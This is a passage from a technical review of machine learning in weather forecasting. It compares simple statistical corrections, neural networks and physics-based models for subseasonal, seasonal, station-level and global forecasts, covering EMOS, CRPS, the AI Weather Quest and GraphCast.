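If the week had been in the driest fifth, the forecast would have scored 1.765 and climatology 1.2, for a skill score of −0.47.

Average scores are much smaller than 0.39, even for good forecasts. If the probabilities in the table were exactly right every week, the average skill score would be 0.08. A score of 0.06 for rainfall can therefore come from useful forecasts, such as one that gives the wettest fifth more than twice the probability of the driest.

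### Simple corrections against deep networks in the United States

Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues (2021), in *SubseasonalClimateUSA*, compared simple learned models with deep networks at 862 grid points across the contiguous United States. They hindcast two-week average temperature and total rainfall for every Wednesday from 2011 to 2020. Their baselines were persistence, the climatology of 1981 to 2010, and the US physics-based model CFSv2 with a standard correction.

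The standard correction removes the model's average error. If CFSv2's past forecasts for late June average 30 mm at some place and the observed average is 42 mm, the forecaster adds 12 mm to each new forecast. Mouatadid and colleagues built three models on ideas of this kind:

- CFSv2++ applies the same correction, but uses past errors to decide which dates to include in the averages and how many CFSv2 forecasts to combine.
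- Persistence++ is a regression at each grid point on climatology, recent measurements and the CFSv2 forecast.
- Climatology++ averages past observations, but chooses how many years and which days around the target date to use. It ignores current conditions entirely.

The table gives results for 15 to 28 days ahead. The middle columns compare each model's RMSE with climatology's, so negative numbers are better. The last columns give the correlation between forecast and observed anomalies.

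| Model | RMSE, temperature | RMSE, rainfall | Correlation, temperature | Correlation, rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three simple models | −6.3% | −1.8% | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Persistence++ | −5.9% | −0.9% | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| CFSv2++ | −5.8% | −0.6% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Climatology++ | −1.9% | −1.2% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| CFSv2, standard correction | +0.1% | +8.4% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Salient 2.0 (neural network) | +7.1% | +5.2% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
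| Informer (neural network) | +41% | +11% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| N-BEATS (neural network) | +47% | +29% | 0.09 | 0.05 |

All three networks did worse than climatology for both temperature and rainfall. The simple models beat climatology for both, though only slightly for rainfall. In each of the ten years, one of the simple models or their average had the lowest rainfall RMSE of all the methods.

Climatology++ had the lowest rainfall RMSE of any single model, although it uses no information about the current season. Part of its gain probably comes from replacing an outdated average. The benchmark's correlation score is also higher when a forecast is wetter or drier than average everywhere and the observations lean the same way. Rainfall is often below average because a few very wet fortnights raise the average, so a forecast based on the median can score well without predicting any particular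 wet or dry spell.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Mouatadid and colleagues designed the models that performed best themselves. Two of the three networks, Informer and N-BEATS, are general time-series models, so a network designed for this task might have done better.

The same approach also improved forecasts from ECMWF's stronger physics-based model. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022) reports that temperature skill in the contiguous United States rose by 60 to 90% over baselines of 0.18 to 0.25, and rainfall skill by 40 to 69% over baselines of 0.11 to 0.15.

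### Cautious models and a cold wave

*Learning and Dynamical Models for Sub-seasonal Climate Forecasting* (He, Li and colleagues, 2021) covers only temperature, also forecast 15 to 28 days ahead, at 508 grid points in the western United States. It compares four learning methods with two physics-based models, CFSv2 and NASA's GEOS. The test period began in July 2017 and ended in June 2020 for GEOS and in March 2019 for CFSv2. The researchers chose the learning methods' settings using data from 2012 to 2016, before the test period.

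On most dates, three of the methods had squared error close to climatology's or lower: boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), a linear regression that drops weak predictors, and nearest neighbours. The fourth, a neural network, often did worse than climatology when scored across the map on a given date, as did the physics-based models. But when scored at individual places over time, the network and the boosted trees did best.

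He and colleagues averaged only four simulations from each physics-based model, which put those models at a disadvantage. If the simulations had no skill, the random variation left in a four-simulation average would raise its squared error 25% above climatology's. By comparison, the CFSv2 forecasts in SubseasonalClimateUSA averaged 32 simulations.

The learning methods avoided large errors by forecasting small anomalies. For 6 January 2020, GEOS forecast temperatures as much as 8 °C below average, while the region was up to 8 °C above average. The boosted trees stayed within 1.5 °C of average. Forecasting small anomalies worked poorly in the cold wave of early 2019, when temperatures in the central United States fell to 15 °C below average. Both physics-based models beat the trees from December 2018 to February 2019. The training data contained few comparable events, whereas the physics-based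 models could simulate the effect of the stratospheric warming that preceded the cold.

Combining the statistical and physics-based models worked better. When He and colleagues gave GEOS forecasts to the trees as an extra input, the average correlation across the map rose from 0.09 to 0.13. For the linear regression it rose from 0.12 to 0.16, though that difference could be chance. With CFSv2 forecasts, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.18 for the trees and from 0.19 to 0.23 for the regression. The regression did better than the trees in all of these tests.

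### Spring rainfall in south-eastern Australia

Far fewer cases are available for forecasting seasonal rainfall. *Forecasting seasonal rainfall in SE Australia using Empirical Orthogonal Functions* (Marčelja, 2024) used ocean temperatures in June or July to forecast September and October rainfall in Victoria, the Murray–Darling basin and the wider south-east. Only data since 2000 were useful, because the relationships between ocean and rainfall change over decades. That left about 25 years, which Marčelja typically divided into 14 to 17 for training, 5 to 7 for validation and one or more for testing. The networks had three to five layers but only one nonlinear step.

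The best predictor was the main pattern of July temperatures in the Indian Ocean. Its correlation with spring rainfall in the Murray–Darling basin was 0.66, compared with 0.44 for the standard Indian Ocean Dipole index. With July data, the networks reproduced the very wet springs of 2016 and 2022 but missed 2013 and 2020.

Marčelja reports that the networks beat linear methods for spring rainfall, but gives no scores for the linear methods. Those methods could also have done well, since a regression on the July pattern alone would explain 0.66², or 44%, of the variance in the years used to fit it. Most of the displayed hindcasts are also for validation years. In one check, 2020 to 2023 were kept out of training and validation and the forecasts changed little, but four years are too few to show that the networks were better.

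The ocean's correlations with rainfall were weaker outside spring, and in winter they were 0.2 to 0.4. Marčelja's networks could not produce usable forecasts from such weak signals, and Marčelja concludes from other researchers' work that linear regression is better at those times.

### A transformer for seasonal forecasts of the whole globe

Palma and colleagues used a much larger network, trained on about 20,000 years of simulations from four climate models. The network uses transformers, which learn how strongly each part of the map should influence every other part. It takes monthly maps of five variables from the previous six months and produces many possible maps of the next season's temperature and rainfall. A separate curve, fitted only to earlier years, supplies the long-term warming trend.

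The network was tested on the seasons of 2001 to 2021 against the climatology of 1981 to 2000 and SEAS5, ECMWF's physics-based seasonal system. Much of its skill for temperature came from the warming trend. Beyond the trend, it beat climatology mainly in the tropics and over the oceans, where El Niño provides a signal. It beat SEAS5 in some land areas, including parts of the United States, Europe and north-west Africa, but SEAS5 was better near the equator and over most oceans.

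Rainfall forecasts were weaker. The network improved on climatology by more than 20% in places such as northern South America, Australia and eastern and southern Africa. But it beat SEAS5 in only a few regions, mostly small parts of Europe, Eurasia, the United States and South America.

Some of these regions may be due to chance, because each season has only 21 test years. A global map on the network's 5° grid has about 2,600 cells. Even if the network had no advantage anywhere, about 130 cells would on average pass a significance test at the 95% level, often in clusters because neighbouring cells have similar weather.

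### The AI Weather Quest

All of these results are hindcasts. The largest live test at this range is the AI Weather Quest, a contest that ECMWF started in August 2025. Every week, teams submit global forecasts from up to three models, giving the probability that temperature, rainfall and air pressure will fall in each quintile 19 to 25 and 26 to 32 days ahead. ECMWF scores the forecasts against its reanalysis, using only land areas for temperature and rainfall, and publishes the ranked probability skill scores every week. Competition periods last 13 weeks.

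Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, divide the entries into three types. Data-driven models learn from past weather and use no physics-based forecast. Post-processing models correct physics-based forecasts, and hybrids combine those forecasts with observations in one system. About half of the models with complete records were data-driven.

ECMWF judges whether an entry beats climatology by its average score over the three variables, not by rainfall alone. From September to November 2025, 13 teams submitted enough forecasts for a full score and five beat climatology. From December to February, seven of 18 did, so the share hardly changed, from 38% to 39%. *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (ECMWF, August 2026) likewise found that much of the growth in the number of skilful models came from new entrants, and that the number among established models was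 fairly stable.

Rainfall was especially hard for physics-based models. Guan and colleagues report that in the autumn of 2025, the corrected models of all six forecasting centres did worse than climatology, though an average of the six did better. MicroDuet, their own entry, which post-processes ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, won for every variable in both weeks. Its rainfall scores were 0.06 to 0.07, twice those of the six-model average in week three and three times in week four.

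MicroDuet combines a transformer with two light correction models. One adjusts the forecast probabilities for each place and date. The other, a successor to Persistence++, blends the forecast with recent observations and climatology. In 2024 hindcasts, these light models raised the transformer's rainfall skill by 68 to 98% and its temperature skill by 5 to 7%.

Simpler corrections also did well. The table compares ECMWF's physics-based model with an entry called LPM for December 2025 to February 2026, using results from ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026).

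| Entry | Rainfall, week 3 | Rainfall, week 4 | Temperature, week 3 | Temperature, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 0.065 | 0.046 | 0.089 | 0.057 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 0.013 | −0.005 | 0.062 | 0.036 |

LPM has no trained parameters. It calculates the probabilities from the ECMWF model's forecasts twice, once with the boundaries between fifths taken from the model's hindcasts and once with boundaries from observed weather. It then blends the results. For temperature, it also subtracts the ECMWF model's average error over the previous four weeks.

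Part of the learned models' advantage for rainfall comes from a weak baseline. Forecasting centres normally use the hindcast boundaries, which correct the model's systematic errors. This helps greatly for temperature, but Guan and colleagues found that it reduced the skill of ECMWF's rainfall forecasts for 2016 to 2024 from 0.023 to nearly zero.

The best data-driven and hybrid models beat ECMWF's physics-based model significantly for rainfall, but not for temperature or pressure. MicroDuet was the only entry to beat it on all three. Data-driven models have since improved, and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS-SUBS, now matches the skill of its physics-based ensemble from week two to week six.

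An AI weather model can forecast rainfall very badly without a suitable correction. Fahamu, a team at an East African climate centre, ran an AI weather model from ECMWF out to week three. In ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025), the model's weekly scores range from −1.00 to −1.45 for rainfall and from −0.19 to 0.08 for temperature. A forecast that gave the driest fifth a 100% chance everywhere, every week, would score about −1.5. The model's rainfall was probably far too low or too high almost everywhere, and a simple correction could have reduced that error.

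### What a live contest can and cannot settle

Because teams submit their forecasts before the outcome is known, they cannot tune their models to the test weeks, and they can use only the data available that day. A common score and a public record make it harder for teams to report only the variables or seasons they forecast well.

The correction models' hindcasts, made from ECMWF's forecasts for 2016 to 2024, had a rainfall skill of about 0.07. MicroDuet's live scores in its first season were almost the same. India's monsoon forecasts, by contrast, did worse in real time than in hindcasts.

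Each period has only 13 weekly forecasts, and scores vary widely between weeks. Fahamu's temperature scores had a standard deviation of 0.09, so a 13-week average would have a standard error of about 0.025 even if the weeks were independent. LPM's lead over ECMWF for temperature in week three was only slightly larger, at 0.027. Comparing two models week by week is more precise, because both forecast the same weather, but it does not show how they would do in other years.

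ECMWF also found that scores were particularly high during the current El Niño and recent heatwaves, so models may do worse when the Pacific is neutral. It considers even a full year too short to judge AIFS-SUBS, because the model's skill comes largely from events that occur a few times a year. The AIFS-SUBS developers therefore kept 2007 to 2011 out of the training data as a test period.

With dozens of models in the contest, luck also influences which one leads. MicroDuet's team led the first two periods but was not among the three top scorers that ECMWF featured for March to May 2026 in its *Awards Webinars*. Salient 2.0 descends from a winning entry in an earlier year-long live contest in the United States. It was the best of the three networks in SubseasonalClimateUSA, but its errors from 2011 to 2020 were larger than climatology's for both temperature and rainfall. The earlier contest's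 scoring may explain part of the difference, because it used only correlation, which does not penalise forecast anomalies that are too large.

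## Correcting weather forecasts at individual stations: regression and neural networks

Several of the best forecasts in the previous section came from correcting a physics-based model instead of replacing it. Weather services also correct model forecasts of the next few days' weather, usually at individual weather stations, where they can compare past forecasts with measurements.

A weather model's ensemble forecasts are often biased at a given station. The model calculates averages over grid boxes, which may be 25 km wide, and a mountain station can lie far above the average ground height in its box. Air cools by roughly 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so a station 200 m above the model's ground would be about 1.3 °C colder than the forecast.

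The ensemble is also often too narrow, meaning that its members differ less from one another than from the actual weather. *Spatially adaptive post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2013) reports that, at 504 German stations, ranges that should have contained the temperature 81% of the time did so only 25.6% of the time.

### Ensemble model output statistics

The standard regression method is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues introduced in 2005. For temperature, it turns the ensemble into a normal distribution, or bell curve:

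mean = a + b × ensemble mean

variance = c + d × ensemble variance

The coefficients a and b correct the bias. The constant c adds uncertainty that the ensemble lacks, such as that caused by the difference between a station and its grid box. The coefficient d determines how much the width of the forecast changes from day to day.

Suppose that five members forecast 11, 11.5, 12, 12.5 and 13 °C. Their mean is 12 °C and their variance is 0.5. If past data gave a = −1.5, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 2.5, then

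mean = −1.5 + 1 × 12 = 10.5 °C

variance = 1 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 2.25

The standard deviation is √2.25 = 1.5 °C, so the temperature should fall between 8 and 13 °C nine times in ten. No ensemble member predicts a temperature below 11 °C, but the corrected forecast gives a 63% chance of one.

### Fitting with the continuous ranked probability score

To choose the four coefficients, the modeller needs a score that penalises both bias and the wrong width. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares cumulative probabilities, as the ranked probability score does, but at every possible temperature instead of in a few categories:

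CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature of z or lower, and H(z) is 0 below the observed temperature and 1 from there upwards. For an ensemble, the integral simplifies to

CRPS = average distance between a member and the observation − ½ × average distance between two members

The second average runs over all pairs, including each member paired with itself. If the forecast is a single number, this term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. The score therefore has the units of the forecast, and lower is better. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

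CRPS = σ × [z × (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (observation − μ) ÷ σ

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The table applies both formulas to the example.

| Observed temperature | CRPS, raw ensemble | CRPS, corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 9 °C | 2.60 °C | 0.90 °C |
| 12 °C | 0.20 °C | 0.90 °C |

The correction makes the forecast worse on the days when the raw ensemble happens to be right. It is worthwhile only if it lowers the average score over many days.

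The average CRPS is lowest when the width of the forecast distribution matches the size of the forecast's errors. If an unbiased forecast has errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, a distribution with the same standard deviation has an average CRPS of 0.85 °C. The average rises to 0.98 °C if the distribution is a third as wide or twice as wide. To fit EMOS, the computer adjusts a, b, c and d until the average CRPS over the training period stops falling.

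### Temperature at German stations

Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, compared EMOS with neural networks for correcting the ECMWF 50-member ensemble's 48-hour temperature forecasts at 537 German stations. They trained each model on 2015 alone (about 181,000 cases) and again on 2007 to 2015 (about 1.6 million), then tested it on 2016, when 499 stations had data.

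Their networks had two outputs, the mean and the standard deviation of a normal distribution, and used the average CRPS as the error to minimise. The simplest was almost the same as EMOS with one set of coefficients for all stations. The others added up to three things:

- Extra predictors, such as forecasts of cloud, sunshine, humidity and soil moisture, and the heights of the station and the model's ground.
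- Station embeddings. An embedding is a short list of numbers, two in this case, that represents a station. Training adjusts these numbers along with the weights, so that the network can treat stations differently.
- A hidden layer with a nonlinear function, which the linear networks in the table lack.

| Model | CRPS, trained on 2015 | CRPS, trained on 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.16 | 1.16 |
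| EMOS, same coefficients everywhere | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| EMOS, separate for each station | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| EMOS, separate, with extra predictors | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Linear network, temperature only | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Linear network, extra predictors | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Linear network, embeddings | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Linear network, both | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Nonlinear network, extra predictors | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Nonlinear network, both | 0.82 | 0.78 |

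The nine-year version of the best network had 24,116 parameters and about 67 training cases for each, compared with two for the largest Nile network. Even allowing for stations that share the same weather, the best network had far more data than any of the seasonal models.

### Where the improvement came from

With nine years of training data, adding either extra predictors or station embeddings reduced the linear network's CRPS by 10%, and adding both reduced it by 14%.

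In a linear network, a station's two embedding values can only shift the forecast mean and standard deviation by constant amounts. Even so, the linear network with embeddings scored 0.91, almost the same as the EMOS models fitted separately to each station (0.90). Most of the benefit of separate fitting therefore came from correcting each station's constant errors.

The hidden layer did not improve the forecasts when temperature was the only forecast variable. It reduced the CRPS by about 5% when the network had extra predictors, and by 10% when it also had station embeddings. But the hidden layer also lets a station's embedding change how the forecast responds to cloud or humidity, so part of the 10% probably comes from treating stations differently rather than from nonlinear relationships.

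Separate regressions can do this too, because each station has its own weights. Rasp and Lerch added extra predictors to EMOS and fitted it by repeatedly adjusting the weight of the most useful predictor. This version scored 0.80, which was 11% better than the separate regressions without extra predictors. The best network improved the score by only about another 3%. Rasp and Lerch do not report separate networks for each station, so their results don't show how much training on all stations together helps.

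The network led by a small margin but was the best of all the methods at 73.5% of stations. It was significantly better than EMOS with extra predictors at 30% of stations and significantly worse at no more than 2%. On the coast and offshore, where errors depend strongly on the location, the separate models tended to do better.

Only the more complex models improved with the longer training period. EMOS with four coefficients per station scored 0.90 whether trained on one year of data or nine, while the best network and EMOS with extra predictors improved by 4 to 5%.

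The ensemble's spread was of little use because its correlation with the size of the forecast error was only 0.15. The network therefore mostly widened every forecast, almost doubling the average spread.

All of these scores come from one test year, 2016. Rasp and Lerch also call 2016 their validation set and mention design changes that did not improve the validation score, so they may have used the test year to choose between designs. That would make the best scores slightly too good.

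### A benchmark shared by several groups

*The EUPPBench postprocessing benchmark dataset v1.0* (Demaeyer, Bhend and colleagues, 2023) compared eight methods on the same data. Each method corrected temperature forecasts up to five days ahead at stations in central and western Europe. The methods were tested on forecasts from 2017 and 2018 after training on hindcasts for earlier years. They could use the temperature forecast and fixed information such as the station's height, but no other weather variables.

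Correction reduced the CRPS by up to 50% for the first forecast days and by 10 to 40% on day five. Most methods performed similarly, including EMOS and a network like Rasp and Lerch's. This fits the German results, in which the hidden layer helped the network much only when it had extra predictors.

Another network, ANET, had the lowest errors, mainly at stations above 1,000 m. It processes each ensemble member separately before combining them. But *Ensemble weather forecast post-processing with a flexible probabilistic neural network approach* (2023) found that a later version did as well or slightly better using only the ensemble's mean and variance. ANET's advantage may instead come from training on all stations and forecast times together.

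Correction makes forecasts much wider, a side effect that Baran and Mihalina (2026) tried to reduce in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*. They trained networks on EUPPBench data from 2017 and added a penalty for wide ranges to the CRPS. In 2018 the forecast ranges were 8 to 12% narrower, and the CRPS was no worse. In theory the CRPS alone should give the best width, but they argue that training can settle on a poorer solution and that the penalty pushes it towards a more accurate mean.

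### Wind gusts at the German weather service

In *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024) compared neural networks with ModelMIX, a regression system that the German weather service had developed for weather warnings but had not yet put into operation. They forecast the probability of gusts above 25 knots (46 km/h) up to 21 hours ahead at 170 stations. For the main comparison, they trained on data up to the end of 2019 and tested on data from 2020.

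EMOS, which used only the gust forecasts, improved on the raw ensemble but did worse than ModelMIX, which uses about 300 predictors. The networks did best except in the first few hours, when ModelMIX benefited from the latest wind measurements. A network that was also given these measurements did slightly better than ModelMIX in those hours too. Both improved on the raw ensemble by much more than they differed from each other.

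Recent measurements can also link forecasts at different places. *STIPP* (2026) describes a network for the French Alps that uses the last six hours of observations from all its stations to forecast the weather at those stations together, hour by hour. Separate corrections for each station cannot show whether, for example, two neighbouring valleys will have strong winds at the same time.

### Rainfall: zeros and heavy tails

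A normal distribution is a poor choice for rainfall because it allows negative amounts and underestimates the chance of downpours. Forecasters usually handle the negative amounts by treating the probability below zero as the chance of a dry day. For example, a normal distribution with a mean of 1 mm and a standard deviation of 3 mm gives a 37% chance of a dry day. But the chance of more than 10 mm is still only 0.13%.

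In 2015, Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill used a gamma distribution in this way, shifting it left so that part of it lies below zero. With the same standard deviation and the same 37% chance of a dry day, the exponential, the simplest gamma distribution, gives a 2.2% chance of more than 10 mm, about 17 times as high as the previous distribution gives. EMOS links the parameters of the shifted gamma distribution to the ensemble, and a neural network can do the same.

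*Improving prediction of heavy rainfall in the Mediterranean with Neural Networks* (Pujol, Baggio and colleagues, 2025) forecasts only whether rainfall will exceed a threshold, which avoids having to choose a distribution. Their network combined station measurements with forecasts from two French physics-based models, Arome and Arpege, for 2016 to 2018. In south-eastern France, the thresholds for 24-hour rainfall ranged from 14 mm, which 5% of cases exceed, to 90 mm, which 0.1% exceed.

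They judged forecasts by the Peirce skill score:

score = share of events forecast correctly − share of non-events with a false alarm

For the 14 mm threshold, the raw Arome forecast scored about 0.6, and a network that corrected it scored about 0.8. The version of the network with all the inputs performed best across all periods from 1 to 24 hours.

This score can be high despite many false alarms when events are rare. A model that catches 90% of events and gives false alarms on 10% of other days scores 0.8. Over 1,000 days with 50 events, it gives 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones. Pujol and colleagues accept more false alarms because they consider missed floods much worse.

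The comparison with raw Arome also gives the network an advantage. They explain that the score is highest when the forecaster warns as soon as the probability exceeds the event's usual frequency, here 5%. They trained the network to do this, while the raw forecast counted as a warning only if Arome predicted 14 mm. A simple regression on Arome's rainfall could also warn at 5%, but they did not test one. The network still beat Arome on two other scores that penalise false alarms more.

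Evidence that networks beat regression is weaker for rain than for temperature. Pujol and colleagues cite two studies in which networks corrected global rainfall forecasts better than other methods. EUPPBench contains rainfall data, but its first comparison covered only temperature.

### Rare events with few precedents

Pujol and colleagues report that their network predicted the rarest 0.1% of events about as well as the rarest 5%. But their test set was a random 5% of the days from the same three years. For 24-hour rainfall in the south-east, the test set contains about 7,500 station-days. Only about eight of these would exceed the highest threshold, and several of those could come from one storm.

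A model fitted to one station has no storms to learn from if that station has never recorded one, so modellers combine data from many stations. Neural networks trained on all stations do this automatically, as do the river-flow networks trained on many catchments. Regression can also combine stations. ModelMIX fits separate equations for each station at low wind thresholds, but for gusts above 33 knots it combines stations into nine groups with similar climates.

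The network in *A machine-learning approach to thunderstorm forecasting through post-processing of simulation data* goes further and uses no information about place, date or time of day, so a storm anywhere in its Central European area can serve as a training example for everywhere else.

Even with combined data, thunderstorms were so rare that the network learned to forecast "no storm" every time. The researchers therefore trained it on equal numbers of storm and non-storm cases and then corrected its probabilities:

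corrected probability = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × (1 − g) ÷ g)

where p is the network's output and g is the true frequency of storms. If storms occur in 2% of cases, an output of 90% becomes 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 49) = 16%. Without this step, the network would greatly overstate the risk. All of its data came from the summer of 2021, so the test does not show how well it works in other years.

Forecasts are harder still to correct at places without a weather station, because modellers have no past measurements there to fit a regression or an embedding. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) compares EMOS with three kinds of network for this task in Germany and is, by its own account, the first systematic comparison.

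### When the weather model is upgraded

Corrections work only if the weather model keeps making the same errors. If an upgrade reduces a model's warm bias at a station from 1.5 °C to 0.3 °C, the old correction still subtracts 1.5 °C and makes the forecast 1.2 °C too cold.

After a weather model is upgraded, modellers can train the correction on only the data since the upgrade, but then they have few cases. Alternatively, they can keep the old data and add an input that is 0 before the upgrade and 1 after it, so that the correction can change at that point. Primo and colleagues tested both approaches on wind gusts. The German weather service had replaced its regional model in February 2021, so they trained one network on data from then until June 2022 and another on data from March 2017 onwards. They tested both networks on the following year.

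The longer record gave slightly better results, although most of it came from the old model. EMOS, by contrast, did better in preliminary tests when it used only data from after the latest upgrade. A regression with few coefficients needs less data, so it benefits less from older forecasts.

Both networks had more than a year of data from the new model, so this test does not cover the first months after an upgrade. The 2020 review *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* notes that corrections often get worse for a while after a model change, even with methods that keep adding new data. For rare events, it suggests that a long record containing upgrades may still be better than a short one without them.

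A weather centre can avoid the problem by running its new model on past dates. For EUPPBench, ECMWF supplied such hindcasts, which it makes twice a week for the same date in each of the previous 20 years. They give the modeller two decades of data from the current model, but they take a lot of computing time.

### Correcting AI weather models

Global AI weather models also make systematic errors at individual stations. Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, applied the Australian weather service's existing correction system to AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, without changing any settings. The system, which is not a neural network, subtracts each grid point's average error over the previous 30 days and then adjusts the probabilities to match how often events occurred.

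The test covered temperature, dew point and wind speed at 569 stations from April to July 2024. The correction improved AIFS about as much as it improved ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Combining AIFS with two physics-based forecasts was significantly better than combining the physics-based forecasts alone, even when AIFS was not the most accurate of the three. The test lasted only about 16 weeks and did not include a full summer.

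A 30-day window adapts quickly to an upgrade but contains too few cases to train a large network. New AI models have the same problem because their archives are short; ECMWF's AI ensemble has been in operation only since July 2025. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared wind forecasts from ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles, and used only EMOS and a simple form of quantile regression because these need little training data. An AI model can produce decades of hindcasts with little computation, but those for years in its training data would probably be too accurate to show its usual errors.

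There is also no clear evidence that neural networks correct the forecasts of AI models better than simpler methods do. Trotta and colleagues cite a test on Pangu-Weather forecasts in which a neural network had no significant advantage over a simpler statistical method.

However, starting from an AI forecast does help. *Improving Predictions of Convective Storm Wind Gusts through Statistical Post-Processing* (2025) compared networks that corrected Pangu-Weather's forecasts with networks that predicted gusts directly from the current weather. Using Pangu-Weather roughly tripled the skill score for forecasts one to three days ahead.

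Weather services have been slow to replace regression. In January 2024, Primo and colleagues wrote that hardly any of the new machine learning methods were in operational use. The German service was still using linear regression to correct its forecasts for 5,400 places worldwide, and its full system covered about 150 weather variables up to ten days ahead. Private companies are also developing networks, including one at The Weather Company to correct hourly rainfall probabilities across the contiguous United States (Hamill 2026, *Methodological Changes to the Attention ResUNet Hourly Precipitation Postprocessor*).

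## Global weather forecasts: AI models, older baselines and record-breaking events

The corrections in the previous section adjust the output of a weather model, while a global AI weather model replaces the weather model itself. The AI model starts from the present state of the whole atmosphere and forecasts the weather everywhere for the next ten to fifteen days.

GraphCast is compared with a physics-based model because regression and Markov chains cannot use as much information at once. In the version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used, one state of the atmosphere contains about 5.4 million numbers. A regression that predicted each of them from the whole state six hours earlier would need about 29 trillion weights, roughly 100 times as many as there are numbers in the training data. A Markov chain needs a short list of states that recur often enough to count, and the global weather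 never repeats itself. GraphCast needs far fewer weights than the regression because it applies the same ones across the globe.

### From reanalysis to a ten-day forecast

To estimate the present weather, a forecasting centre takes a short-range forecast and adjusts it to fit the latest observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft. The result, called an analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast. A reanalysis applies one fixed version of this method to past decades. It estimates temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at every point on a grid, even where nobody measured them.

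Most global AI models were trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, at a grid spacing of 0.25° (about 28 km at the equator). ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) describes ERA5's successor, which will cover more than 75 years. The first part should appear towards the end of 2027.

Training typically uses atmospheric states six hours apart. The network receives one state (GraphCast takes the latest two), and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error in its forecast of the next. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, with each output fed back in as the next input. To limit the build-up of errors, developers often continue training on several steps in a row, covering up to three days for GraphCast and 13 days for one version of the Chinese model FuXi. A finished AI model runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based one.

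Most AI models still need a physics-based analysis to start from. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that forecasts directly from observations, which the centre is now working to run in real time.

### Why squared error blurs a forecast

As with daily rainfall, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm five days away is equally likely to hit a town, bringing winds of 30 m/s, or miss it, leaving winds of 10 m/s. Training on squared error favours a forecast of 20 m/s, even though neither outcome has that wind speed.

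On a map, the same averaging replaces a sharp storm with a broad, weak one. A sharp storm forecast in the wrong place adds error both there and where the storm actually goes. The blurring increases with lead time because the possible outcomes spread further apart.

Ensemble models avoid this by producing many possible outcomes. One way to do this is to train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). In the example, an ensemble with one member at 30 m/s and one at 10 m/s has a CRPS of 5 m/s whichever speed occurs, while a single forecast of 20 m/s has a CRPS of 10 m/s. Google's WeatherNext 2, also known as FGN, is trained on this score. It combines four separately trained networks and randomly perturbs each one.

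Google's GenCast uses diffusion. Each member of its forecast ensemble starts as random noise, and the network removes the noise in steps, guided by the latest weather, until a plausible next state remains. Different starting noise gives a different member.

### From WeatherBench to GraphCast

Early networks were far behind the physics-based models. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) set up the first common benchmark, using ERA5 data on a coarse grid. Three days ahead, a small convolutional network beat linear regression, and both beat persistence and climatology. But the network's error for upper-level pressure patterns was about four times that of ECMWF's operational model. A network run in repeated six-hour steps did worse than climatology.

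Two years later, *Pangu-Weather* (2022) reported lower errors than ECMWF's operational model from one hour to a week ahead. *GraphCast* (2022) also tested forecasts of extreme heat and cold, defined as the most extreme 2% of values for each place, month and time of day. The test used precision, the share of warnings that prove correct, and recall, the share of events that receive a warning. GraphCast did better than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, five and ten days ahead, but worse 12 hours ahead.

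*WeatherBench 2* (2023) provided a public archive of forecasts and reference data, which let outside researchers run most of the tests on record-breaking events described below.

### AI forecasts in daily use

ECMWF began running its AI model, AIFS, operationally in February 2025. On 1 July it added an ensemble of 51 forecasts, which it runs alongside its physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF upgraded the AI and physics-based systems together on 12 May 2026.

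In ECMWF's comparison, the first version of the AI ensemble improved on the physics-based one by up to 25%, but it was worse for temperatures around 16 km up. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* also compares both ensembles with station measurements, which favour neither system's analysis. Against these measurements, the AI ensemble scored better for temperature near the ground at all lead times.

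AI models can also forecast worse after an upgrade to the physics-based model that supplies their starting states. The upgrade changes those states, just as it changes the errors that a station correction has learned. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that some of the AI model's scores fell after the 2026 upgrade, most of all in the Arctic. Even there, the AI ensemble generally forecast near-ground temperature better than the upgraded physics-based model when both were compared with observations.

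### Rainfall

ECMWF's AI ensemble predicted 24-hour rainfall at stations better than the physics-based ensemble only in the first half of the forecast. Physics-based rainfall forecasts improve slowly, and one recent upgrade raised the ensemble's skill by 0.5 to 1%.

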